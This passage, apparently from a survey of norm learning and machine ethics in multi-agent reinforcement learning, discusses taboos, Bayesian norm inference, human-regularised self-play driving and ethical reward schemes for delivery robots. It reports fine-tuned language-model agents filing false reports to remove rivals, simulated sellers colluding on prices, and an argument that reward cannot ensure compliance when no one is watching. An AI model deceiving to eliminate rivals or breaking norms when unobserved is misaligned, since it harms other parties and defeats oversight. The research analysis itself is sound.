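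In some groups, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared in a different colour to the others, and any agent that punished it gained 15 in reward instead of losing 20. In other groups, a harmless berry was also taboo.

The agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry unless eating it was taboo. When it was, they first became better at punishing offenders and only then began to avoid the berry. Groups with an additional, pointless taboo consistently spent less time poisoned than groups with only the first taboo. Late in training, they also ate fewer taboo berries in total, although twice as many kinds were taboo.

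The explanation is that a second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing, since chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever rule was broken. Avoiding a particular berry is a separate skill, which agents learn faster when punishment is quick and reliable. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more in early training tended to spend less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). The correlation was weaker among populations with two taboos (−0.50). The team also tested individual agents in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one offender. Agents trained with both taboos learned sooner to punish the offender and avoid the poison.

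The group's total reward was higher with the arbitrary rule only in the middle stages of training, because every punishment lowers that total by 20 points and avoiding a harmless berry can mean giving up food. The environment also identified the offenders and rewarded the punishers, so the experiment provides little evidence about where norms come from.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) presents its result as a way to study human culture, which has many arbitrary rules about clothes, hair and gestures. The result does not justify imposing pointless rules on pedestrians, but developers might use such rules in simulation, where robots could practise reporting one another's breaches without harming anyone.

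### Inferring a rule from what people give up

A sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan separate these two functions. The designers give the agent a reason to comply by penalizing it for breaking any norm it has inferred, so the agent needs only the evidence, which it can get by watching others.

Their learner starts with 68 candidate rules and gives each a low probability. It assumes that the others know the norms and mostly follow them while pursuing their own interests. After each action it observes, it updates every rule separately by Bayes' rule:

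P(rule | action) = P(action | rule) × P(rule) / P(action).

The probability that a person takes an action under a given rule, P(action | rule), is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the value of the action to someone who follows the rule. People therefore usually choose what is best for them, but not always.

Suppose a delivery robot watches a human courier meet a pedestrian on the narrow pavement. Stopping costs the courier 2 and pushing past costs nothing, unless there is a norm of giving way, in which case pushing past costs 5. The courier stops with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁰) ≈ 0.119 if there is no norm, and e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.953 if there is one. If the robot starts by giving the norm a probability of 5%, then after seeing the courier stop once it arrives at

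0.953 × 0.05 / (0.953 × 0.05 + 0.119 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30.

| What the robot has seen | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| The courier stops once | 30% |
| Stops a second time | 77% |
| Stops a third time | 96% |
| Then pushes past once | 59% |

The stops are evidence of the norm only because stopping is otherwise against the courier's interests. If a red light would have stopped the courier anyway, stopping is equally likely with and without the norm, so the probability that the norm exists does not change.

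In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents look after an orchard and a river under five norms, such as a duty to clean the river when more than 30% of it was dirty. Within 300 steps, the learner had accepted, on average, 83% of the norms the others practised. But only 32% of the rules it had accepted were norms the others practised, and that share was 6% when they practised just one norm.

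Some of the surplus rules were near-copies of real ones, with a threshold of 40% dirt instead of 30%. Others arose because the learner mistook circumstances for rules. Because regular cleaning kept the river from getting very dirty, the learner concluded that nobody may move when more than 55% of it is dirty. A robot might similarly infer that pavements are off limits in heavy rain. The learner also underestimated a real rule. The farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner, but had to run after the cleaner to do it and often failed, so after 300 steps the learner gave this duty a probability of only about 40%.

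Norms can also disappear from such a group or form where there were none. When novices gradually replaced experienced agents, a ban on overpicking survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties attached to a single role faded even when agents lived for 600. Three novices who started with no norms acted on tentative guesses, saw one another doing so and converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose. Robots that learn mainly from other robots could likewise end up following customs that no person has ever held.

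### Why self-play needs human examples

Self-play can produce unfamiliar conventions even when agents don't infer any rules. Suppose two cars meet on an unmarked road and pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. If the cars happen to keep left 52% of the time early in training, keeping left succeeds slightly more often. They then choose it more, which makes it succeed more, until they always keep left. Another training run may end with all the cars keeping right, so in any given country one of the two policies would drive on the wrong side of the road.

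Copies can also drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times would allow, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out. Their remedy was a small penalty for departing from human behaviour. They first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trained the driving agents by self-play to minimise

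(1 − λ) × (the usual self-play loss) + λ × D.

The weight λ was small, 0.06 in one of the best versions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's choices are from the imitator's:

D = Σ h(a) × ln[h(a) / π(a)].

Here h(a) is the probability that the imitator takes action a, π(a) is the probability that the agent does, and the sum is over all actions. If human couriers yield 90% of the time, a robot that yields 80% of the time has a D of 0.04, and one that yields 10% of the time has a D of 1.76. D grows without limit as the robot's probability of taking an action that people take approaches zero. But D stays small when the robot only rarely does something that people never do. If people always yield, a robot that pushes past 5% of the time has a D of only 0.05. The penalty is therefore good at steering agents towards human conventions but does little to rule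 out occasional breaches.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky's headline figures, a 93% success rate and a 3% collision rate, are for agents driving among copies of themselves in the 200 training scenes. The agents did worse in 10,000 new scenes, especially among replayed human drivers.

| Training | Among copies: reached goal, collided | Among replayed humans: reached goal, collided |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2%, 14.1% | 44.0%, 14.4% |
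| Self-play only | 85.7%, 8.9% | 67.4%, 27.3% |
| Self-play with human data | 86.7%, 6.4% | 76.3%, 14.7% |
| Human data, trained among replayed humans | 76.5%, 10.3% | 72.7%, 11.4% |

Human data nearly halved the self-play agents' collisions with replayed humans. Agents trained among replayed humans collided with them even less often, but also reached their goals less often. All these agents were far too dangerous for a real road, even considering that replayed drivers cannot brake.

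The 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues applied the same idea with far more simulated practice, 20 billion steps instead of 140 million. With 30 minutes of human data, the learned car caused collisions at a rate of 0.7% when driving among replayed humans, a third of the rate for self-play alone. A network trained only to imitate people, using 52 days of driving, had a rate of 1.6%. The collisions caused by the learned car also became milder. With self-play alone, 23% involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for a version guided by human data.

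The guided cars kept longer distances, cut in less and took 64 steps on average to finish a trip, compared with 38 for the unguided cars. The unguided cars hurry partly because the discount factor makes an early arrival worth more, whereas most people just want to arrive on time. But the guided cars left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6%. In the 200 hardest scenes, they still caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time.

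Both studies took their examples only from the autonomous vehicle that recorded each scene, because its track was the most accurate. They treat these examples as human driving, but such a vehicle may behave more cautiously than the traffic around it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns of another problem, that a machine trained on old material could perpetuate norms people have dropped, such as the outdated ideas about parenting in some children's stories. A method that needs only 30 minutes of data makes this problem easier to avoid, since a developer could feasibly make new recordings every year in every city.

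### Norms among language-model agents

Language models have already learned many human norms from text, so it is harder to tell which norms a group of them has developed on its own. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which such agents developed metanorms (norms about enforcing norms) purely by talking to one another. In another system, designers choose the initial norms and the direction of change, and agents that conform better are more likely to reproduce.

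Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, object that much of this research looks for human-like psychology in the models or explicitly gives the agents something to gain or lose. They propose three tests that apply to any group of agents:

- Behaviour becomes more uniform across the group.
- The uniformity disappears when the agents can no longer reward or punish one another, or was at least maintained in that way earlier.
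- Groups that start in similar conditions can settle on different patterns.

Animals that all drink at the only waterhole fail the second test, because the landscape explains their behaviour. High-frequency trading firms fail the third, because competing to react fastest to price changes drives them all towards the highest speed that technology allows, and no market settles on a slower one.

Anagnou and Salge contrast these firms with the simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues, which settled on different prices in different runs and seemed to punish price cuts. It is doubtful that the sellers pass the second test, given later evidence that retaliation does not fully explain their high prices. If they do pass, price collusion is a norm among the sellers, even though their customers would object to it.

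When agents can punish one another, some may do so dishonestly. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let language-model agents report breaches of written norms in three simulated settings. At first, any report permanently removed the accused agent. Half of the agents were models that the team had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the settings. In competitions between marketing agents and between chatbots, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports against rivals, and honest agents disappeared nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In a shared fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for the one that reported it.

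The best remedy was to keep a reliability score for each agent and impose growing penalties for repeated false reports. This halved the rate at which good agents were removed, while bad agents were removed at the same rate as before. A city that let delivery companies' robots report one another would need a similar system, but it would not address breaches that nobody reports.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that unnoticed breaches are a basic problem for training by reward. An agent that always follows a norm and one that follows it only when doing so increases its reward behave identically wherever someone would notice a breach, so reward cannot favour the first. Sanctions therefore cannot guarantee compliance when no one is watching, but agents will not necessarily take advantage of this. The cars in the Tartu study were somewhat cautious around pedestrians even though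 they were not rewarded for it.

### When one district complains less

Suppose the two pavement robots work in a northern and a southern district, and each complaint carries a penalty of 8 for the robot responsible. In the north, 60% of the people a robot pushes past complain. In the south only 15% do, perhaps because fewer of them have the app, speak the language it uses or expect an answer. The average penalty for a push in the north is therefore 4.8, which is above the threshold of 4 that makes yielding dominant, so the robots learn to yield to everyone there. In the south the average is 1.2, which is below the threshold of 2, so they learn to push past everyone, although a push delays people equally in both districts.

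Vinitsky and colleagues' method could widen the gap, because it counts silence as approval. A classifier trained on these complaints would estimate the probability of disapproval at about 0.6 in the north and 0.15 in the south. If the robots could also report one another, they would be rewarded for reporting a push in the north and penalised for reporting the same push in the south. Because people in the south complain less often, the robots would learn that pushing is allowed there but not in the north.

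The other two methods avoid this problem only if people behave the same way in both districts. If human couriers also push past people more often in the south, where they too hear fewer complaints, a Bayesian learner will give the norm a lower probability there, and a robot trained on recordings will copy the difference.

The operator cannot tell from the complaint rate why the south is quiet. Perhaps only 15% of its residents mind and all of them complain, or perhaps 60% mind and a quarter of those complain. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that informal rules for enforcing norms vary substantially between societies, so either is possible. To find out, the operator would have to survey a sample of residents, including people who have never complained.

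If the survey shows that both districts mind equally, the operator has several ways to correct the bias, but some work badly:

- **Hide the district from the robots.** If they spend equal time in each, the average penalty is 3, at which both robots yielding and both robots pushing are equilibria. The robots may also recognise the district from other cues, such as the width of its pavements.
- **Give southern complaints more weight.** A penalty of 32 for each would restore the average of 4.8, but a false complaint would then do four times as much damage.
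- **Penalise pushes instead of complaints.** The robots' own logs can show when they pushed past someone, whether or not that person complained.

Penalising pushes seems best. Complaints help the operator discover that people object to being pushed past, but after that, each person's protection need not depend on their willingness to complain.

Correcting for who complains would give robots a more accurate picture of local norms, but those norms may be bad. For example, a custom of giving way to people who make eye contact and nod leaves blind pedestrians waiting. A classifier, a Bayesian learner and an imitator could all learn that custom correctly, so better data would not solve the problem. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. These methods can identify local norms, but whether a robot should follow them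 depends on what people owe one another, including those whom the norms treat badly.

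## Whose ethics the agents should follow

An ethical reward, a shield and a penalty for breaking a rule all require someone to decide what counts as wrong. Agents can learn this from the people around them, but then they also learn those people's unfair customs. Designers could instead start from one or several ethical theories. They could also try to learn what different groups value, or leave the choice to the people affected.

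### Turning ethical theories into rewards

Utilitarianism judges an act by the total benefit it brings, deontological theories by whether it respects duties, and virtue ethics by the traits of character it expresses, such as fairness or kindness. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) defined simple rewards based on all three. Pairs of Q-learning agents played repeated games in which each could cooperate or defect. In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

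In the table, x is the agent's own payoff and y is the other agent's.

| Agent | Reward | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only this agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | x | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | x + y | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 − \|x − y\| / (x + y) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the other cooperated last time | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |

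After 10,000 rounds, the utilitarian, kind and deontological agents always cooperated with one another. They also cooperated with a selfish agent, which exploited them in all 100 runs. Cooperation still serves the utilitarian agent's goal, since the two payoffs add up to 5 when it is exploited and only 4 when both defect. The deontological agent has no such incentive, because its norm is to cooperate with those who cooperate, and its reward against a defector is 0 whatever it does. It probably cooperates with the selfish agent because of the way the program breaks ties.

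Equality was a poor guide. Mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation, and two equality agents ended up defecting in half of their runs. Equality agents also exploited cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to unfinished learning, because longer training slowly made the equality agents cooperate. An agent that gave equality and kindness equal weight behaved almost exactly like the kind agent.

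Being exploited matters more when an agent acts on someone's behalf. A bargaining agent that is kind to the other side gives away its owner's money, and the owner may not have agreed to that.

In the hypothetical pavement example, these rewards would have other problems. The utilitarian sum of the two robots' rewards leaves out the pedestrian. The equality formula fails when payoffs are losses. If robot A loses 5 and robot B loses nothing, it gives 2, twice the score of a perfectly equal result. The kindness reward works only if somebody has already decided which action is kind. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their versions of the theories are very simplified. Results from pairs of agents may also not apply to crowds, since *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, by the same three researchers, notes that complex patterns can emerge across a population.

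### Helping the worst-off first

How people behave does not show how they ought to behave. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) therefore starts from a principle rather than from observed behaviour. The principle is maximin, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which says to make the position of the worst-off as good as possible.

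The method compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after an agent acts. It adds a fixed bonus to the agent's ordinary reward if that minimum rose and subtracts the same amount if it fell. In the experiments, the bonus was 0.4, and the penalty applied when an agent passed up a chance to raise the minimum.

In one test, four agents each picked berries from their own plot, and some plots were richer than others. An agent could eat its berries or throw them to another agent. Its well-being was the number of steps it could survive on its health and the berries it carried. The ordinary agents in the comparison also earned reward for throwing berries, but nothing extra for helping whoever was worst off.

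| Average over 2,000 episodes | Ordinary agents | Maximin agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Inequality (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The maximin agents more often followed a norm of throwing berries when they were healthy and a neighbour was doing badly. Total well-being rose too, so helping the worst-off did not harm the group overall. But the gain in survival was negligible, and the difference in berries eaten could be due to chance.

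The general formula has a loophole because the bonus does not depend on the size of a change. An agent that raised the minimum in three small steps and then undid them all in one large step would gain 0.4 three times and lose it once. Its net gain would be 0.8, even though the minimum would be back where it started.

The method also requires knowing how well off each person is, which a delivery robot cannot observe. A robot that had to help the worst-off person in view at every step might never deliver a parcel. Rawls proposed his principle for a society's basic institutions, not for each act of its members, and it seems better suited to deciding which streets the robots may use than to choosing their every action.

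Ethical theories can disagree even in the pavement case. Suppose three pedestrians each lose 1 when both robots push, and nothing when both yield. Counting the robots' own losses, the total is 5 if they push and 4 if they yield, so a utilitarian would have them yield. But the worst-off party loses 1 if they push and 2 if they yield, so maximin favours pushing. Maximin gives this result only if a robot's delay counts as though it were a person's. If only the pedestrians count, both theories favour yielding, so in this case deciding who counts matters more than choosing the theory.

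### Averaging principles

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, try to reduce the faults of single principles by combining several. After each act, an agent checks whether total well-being rose (utilitarianism), whether the minimum rose (maximin) and whether everyone moved closer to the average (egalitarianism). Each check gives a bonus, a penalty or nothing. The agent adds the mean of the three results to its ordinary reward, which represents self-interest.

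| Society | Inequality | Fewest berries held by any agent | Total berries | Steps survived, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| Combined | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

The combined agents came first or second on every measure shown, but these are preliminary averages without significance tests, and a lead of 0.37 over 0.38 means little. More strikingly, the maximin society gathered more in total than the utilitarian one, and the egalitarian society did more for its poorest member than the maximin one. Rewarding each act for its immediate effect on a quantity may not be the best way to increase that quantity in the long run.

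An average can also hide a serious objection. If an act slightly raises the total and slightly reduces inequality but leaves the poorest agent starving, two bonuses outweigh one penalty. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention the option of penalising any act that fails even one check. That would protect the poorest agent, but any single principle could then rule out an act, and sometimes no act would pass.

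### Voting when nobody knows which theory is right

Averaging treats every principle as equally credible. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, instead give each theory a credence, which is the probability that it is correct. The obvious way to combine the theories, multiplying each one's scores by its credence and adding the results, requires a common scale, and nothing fixes how many units of utilitarian harm equal one broken duty. Multiplying one theory's scores by a thousand would give it a thousand times the influence, even though the theory on its own would still recommend the same actions.

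Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use voting to decide between the theories. In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and has a budget of votes to use over an episode. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the largest total. This creates a small multi-agent game inside one agent, in which the learners vote tactically. When there is only one decision, each learner casts all its votes for its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence always wins, regardless of how much is at stake for each theory. When there were two decisions in a row, the learners sometimes saved votes for the second if it was more important.

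Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating the votes directly. For each theory i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total score it can expect after taking action a in state s. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ.

Cᵢ is the theory's credence, μᵢ(s) is its average score over the available actions, and σᵢ is the typical spread of its scores. Dividing by σᵢ puts the theories' scores on a common scale.

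One test case is a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit four people unless the agent diverts it towards two others or pushes a man onto the track to stop it. The utilitarian scores count everyone harmed, while the deontological scores count only harm the agent causes and treat pushing the man as especially bad. If the agent only ever faces this situation, the votes are as follows.

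| Action | Utilitarian score and vote | Deontological score and vote | Combined vote at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1, vote 1.07 | −4, vote −1.37 | −0.15 |
| Divert the trolley | −2, vote 0.27 | −1, vote 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Do nothing | −4, vote −1.34 | 0, vote 0.98 | −0.18 |

Diverting the trolley is not ranked first under either theory, but it wins as a compromise whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 27% and 69%. Nash voting never chose it in the ordinary version of the experiment.

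Variance voting has its own weakness, which is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the agent's decision. In a simpler case, the agent can only do nothing, which harms four people, or divert the trolley towards one. It diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding a third option that causes a catastrophe, scored −300 by utilitarianism and −10 by deontology, stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one victim and four almost vanishes. The agent then diverts the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 91%. A designer could therefore change how a robot behaves by adding an absurd action to its list of options.

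Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if a voting rule for three or more options always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options, it must let one voter dictate the result. Ecoffet and Lehman add that the credences could come from the designer or from a survey of the people concerned, so voting between theories turns the question of whose ethics to follow into the question of whose credences to use.

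### Learning what different groups value

A survey would probably find that people care about similar things but rank them differently. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn both what the shared values mean and how different groups rank them. In their method, people compare pairs of behaviours, choosing which serves each value better and which they prefer overall. From these answers, the method learns a way to score behaviour on each value, which is the same for everybody, and a set of weights for how much each value matters to each group.

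Suppose residents judge delivery robots by courtesy and speed. One group might put a weight of 0.8 on courtesy and 0.2 on speed, and another the reverse. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, adjusts the scores and weights to fit those choices, and repeats. It also learns a policy for each group and collects residents' choices about the behaviour these policies produce, so that the scores are accurate for behaviour the agents are likely to show.

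The people in the tests were simulated. In a firefighting game, 15 of them held five different value systems. The method found four or five groups and predicted 97% of overall preferences. In a driving game, 28 people held 14 value systems. The method reduced these to four to six groups and predicted 91% of preferences, but it matched people's judgements of what counted as comfort only 75% of the time.

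These figures are averages over people, so they can hide poor predictions for a minority. If the method predicted every choice of 95 residents but only 60% of the choices of five others, it would still score 98%. The method also assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means. Sighted pedestrians might consider a robot courteous if it stops and flashes a light, while blind pedestrians would need it to make a sound.

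The larger problem is that a separate policy for each group suits a personal assistant better than a robot on a pavement. The robot may meet a pedestrian from one group while carrying a parcel for a customer from another. If the two groups disagree about whether it should stop, knowing what each wants clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

### Who is entitled to choose

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers should look for fair principles rather than true ones. Reasonable people disagree deeply about morality, so a company that built its preferred moral theory into machines would be imposing it on everyone else, even if the theory were correct. Designers can avoid this by choosing principles that people can endorse from different points of view.

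Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows what position they will occupy. Someone choosing this way might turn out to be the robot's owner, a customer or a wheelchair user. The third is to combine people's actual views by voting or another democratic process.

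Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that people agree on norms for each role an agent fills. Residents who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that a delivery robot should wait at a narrow stretch of pavement.

Both proposals depend on who takes part. A public meeting about robots may miss shift workers, children, visitors and anyone who has already stopped using the street. Power also affects negotiations among those who attend. A delivery company can threaten to leave the city more easily than a blind resident can. Imagining a fair agreement corrects for this in principle, but the company would then be guessing what blind pedestrians would accept without getting their consent.

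Voting gives power to majorities. If 60% of residents order deliveries and the rest never do, the 60% could vote to let robots push past everyone. Even without a fixed majority, the result can depend on the voting procedure, for example when three equally large groups each rank three rules in a different order.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Always yield | Take turns | Push past slowly |
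| Customers | Take turns | Push past slowly | Always yield |
| Operators | Push past slowly | Always yield | Take turns |

Two groups prefer always yielding to taking turns, two prefer taking turns to pushing past, and two prefer pushing past to always yielding. Whichever rule wins the first vote loses to the remaining one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. This is the difficulty Arrow's theorem describes, here with people instead of theories as the voters.

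The usual three families of ethical theory come from Western philosophy. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, suggest also drawing on other traditions, including Confucian ideas about the duties of particular roles, the Daoist ideal of not forcing things, and Persian and Islamic ethics. Some of these could be practical. A Daoist-inspired robot, for example, might earn reward for interfering as little as possible and for preferring actions it can reverse. But justice and dignity mean different things in different communities, and they ask researchers to state which meanings their tests assume. A company that sells the same robot in fifty countries would still have to decide whether to vary the robot's behaviour, and local consultation seems the most defensible way to decide matters such as how close it may come to people.

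These objections are reasons not to leave everything to a procedure, but they do not make it legitimate for the company to decide alone. A fair procedure seems right for questions on which the losing side could reasonably accept defeat, such as who waits where a path narrows. It is the wrong way to decide whether robots may knock people over, because no vote could make that acceptable to the person knocked over. People can disagree about which kind of question they are facing, so they need a way to challenge a decision after seeing its effects.

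### Acting morally or only conforming

Even if a city chooses a good moral reward and its robots learn to maximise it, one can still ask whether the robots act morally or only do what a moral agent would do. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* draws on the branch of philosophy that studies what norms and reasons are, in morality and elsewhere, and distinguishes a right act from a fitting response. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly. Someone who gives because most doctors have brown eyes also does the right thing, but for a reason unrelated to what makes it right.

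Rewards are poor substitutes for reasons, according to the paper. Several separate facts can count for and against one act, but a reward is a single number. A reason can also still matter when a stronger one outweighs it. If you break a promise to have dinner with a friend because you are saving a drowning child, you do the right thing but still owe your friend an explanation. A reward of 100 for the rescue minus 10 for the broken promise leaves 90, a total that doesn't show you still owe your friend an explanation.

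Separate rewards for separate values would preserve more of this. But the importance of a reason can change with the situation, which a fixed ranking doesn't allow. For example, a child's welfare outweighs a dinner when the child is drowning, but perhaps not when the child only wants another story.

The paper's test for learning agents seems too weak. It counts a choice as fitting if it belongs to the policy that maximises the moral reward. A car that stopped at a crossing because it mistook the pedestrian for a parked van could pass this test, even though it stopped for the wrong reason.

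*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that works from explicit reasons. In a simulation, it has to carry a package across a narrow bridge, and people sometimes fall into the water. A "moral judge" corrects the agent when it overlooks a reason. The judge was a program in the experiments but could be a group of people. From these corrections, the agent learned the rules that it should rescue anyone who is drowning and not push anyone off the bridge, and that the rescue comes first when the two conflict. A shield then blocks the agent from pushing people, and a separately trained network takes over for rescues.

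Over 1,000 episodes, the agent delivered every package and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which somebody fell in. It also pushed somebody off the bridge in 44 episodes, exactly those in which it found its two duties in conflict. For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent by ethical embedding, which calculates a sufficient weight for the ethical reward. That agent made every delivery, carried out a rescue in all 874 of its episodes with a fall, and never pushed anyone. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time.

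The agent with explicit reasons behaved worse because it applied its ranking even when waiting briefly would have let it fulfill both duties. Dargasz defends the ranking by assuming that the judge does not know how long a person can stay afloat. That may justify the judge, but an agent that can learn how long it has should use that knowledge.

Explicit reasons still have a practical advantage, because someone who disagrees with the agent can see which rule it applied and correct that rule. With the other agent, they can see only its expected reward. But the reasons guide only part of the first agent's behaviour. It learned how to carry out its duties from ordinary rewards, which did not quite match the judge's standard. The judge regarded stepping onto an occupied bridge as a breach, but the network learned only to avoid collisions.

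Ghasemi and Crowley argue that rules fail in unfamiliar situations and that a single reward hides conflicts between values. In their view, a virtuous agent has dispositions that persist when its incentives or partners change. They propose to test for this by swapping an agent's partners and reversing its incentives, but they have not yet run such tests.

One technique they discuss gives the agent a template of virtuous behaviour and penalises it for departing from it. Suppose the template is to yield 95% of the time, and a pavement robot maximises its usual reward minus 10 × (its probability of yielding − 0.95)². With a partner that always yields, yielding instead of pushing lowers the robot's usual reward by 2, and its best rate of yielding is 85%. With a partner that always pushes, yielding lowers that reward by 4, and the best rate falls to 75%. The robot's disposition is much more stable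 than that of an ordinary robot, which would always push, but it still changes with the incentives.

The proposed tests also need care. A robot whose policy is fixed on release will keep yielding after its incentives are reversed because it no longer learns, so its persistence is not evidence of virtue. The test is more informative if the robot keeps learning under the new incentives. Even then, Ghasemi and Crowley wonder whether social learning, templates and the other approaches must all be reduced to one number to maximise, which they think might be a structural limit of standard reinforcement learning.

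A robot's reasons for acting become important when it meets a situation that its training did not cover, or when someone it has harmed asks for a justification. A pedestrian who only wants to get past may not care why it stopped. But telling someone who was harmed that the robot maximised its reward is not enough, and the people who chose the reward have to explain why they chose it and whose interests they counted.
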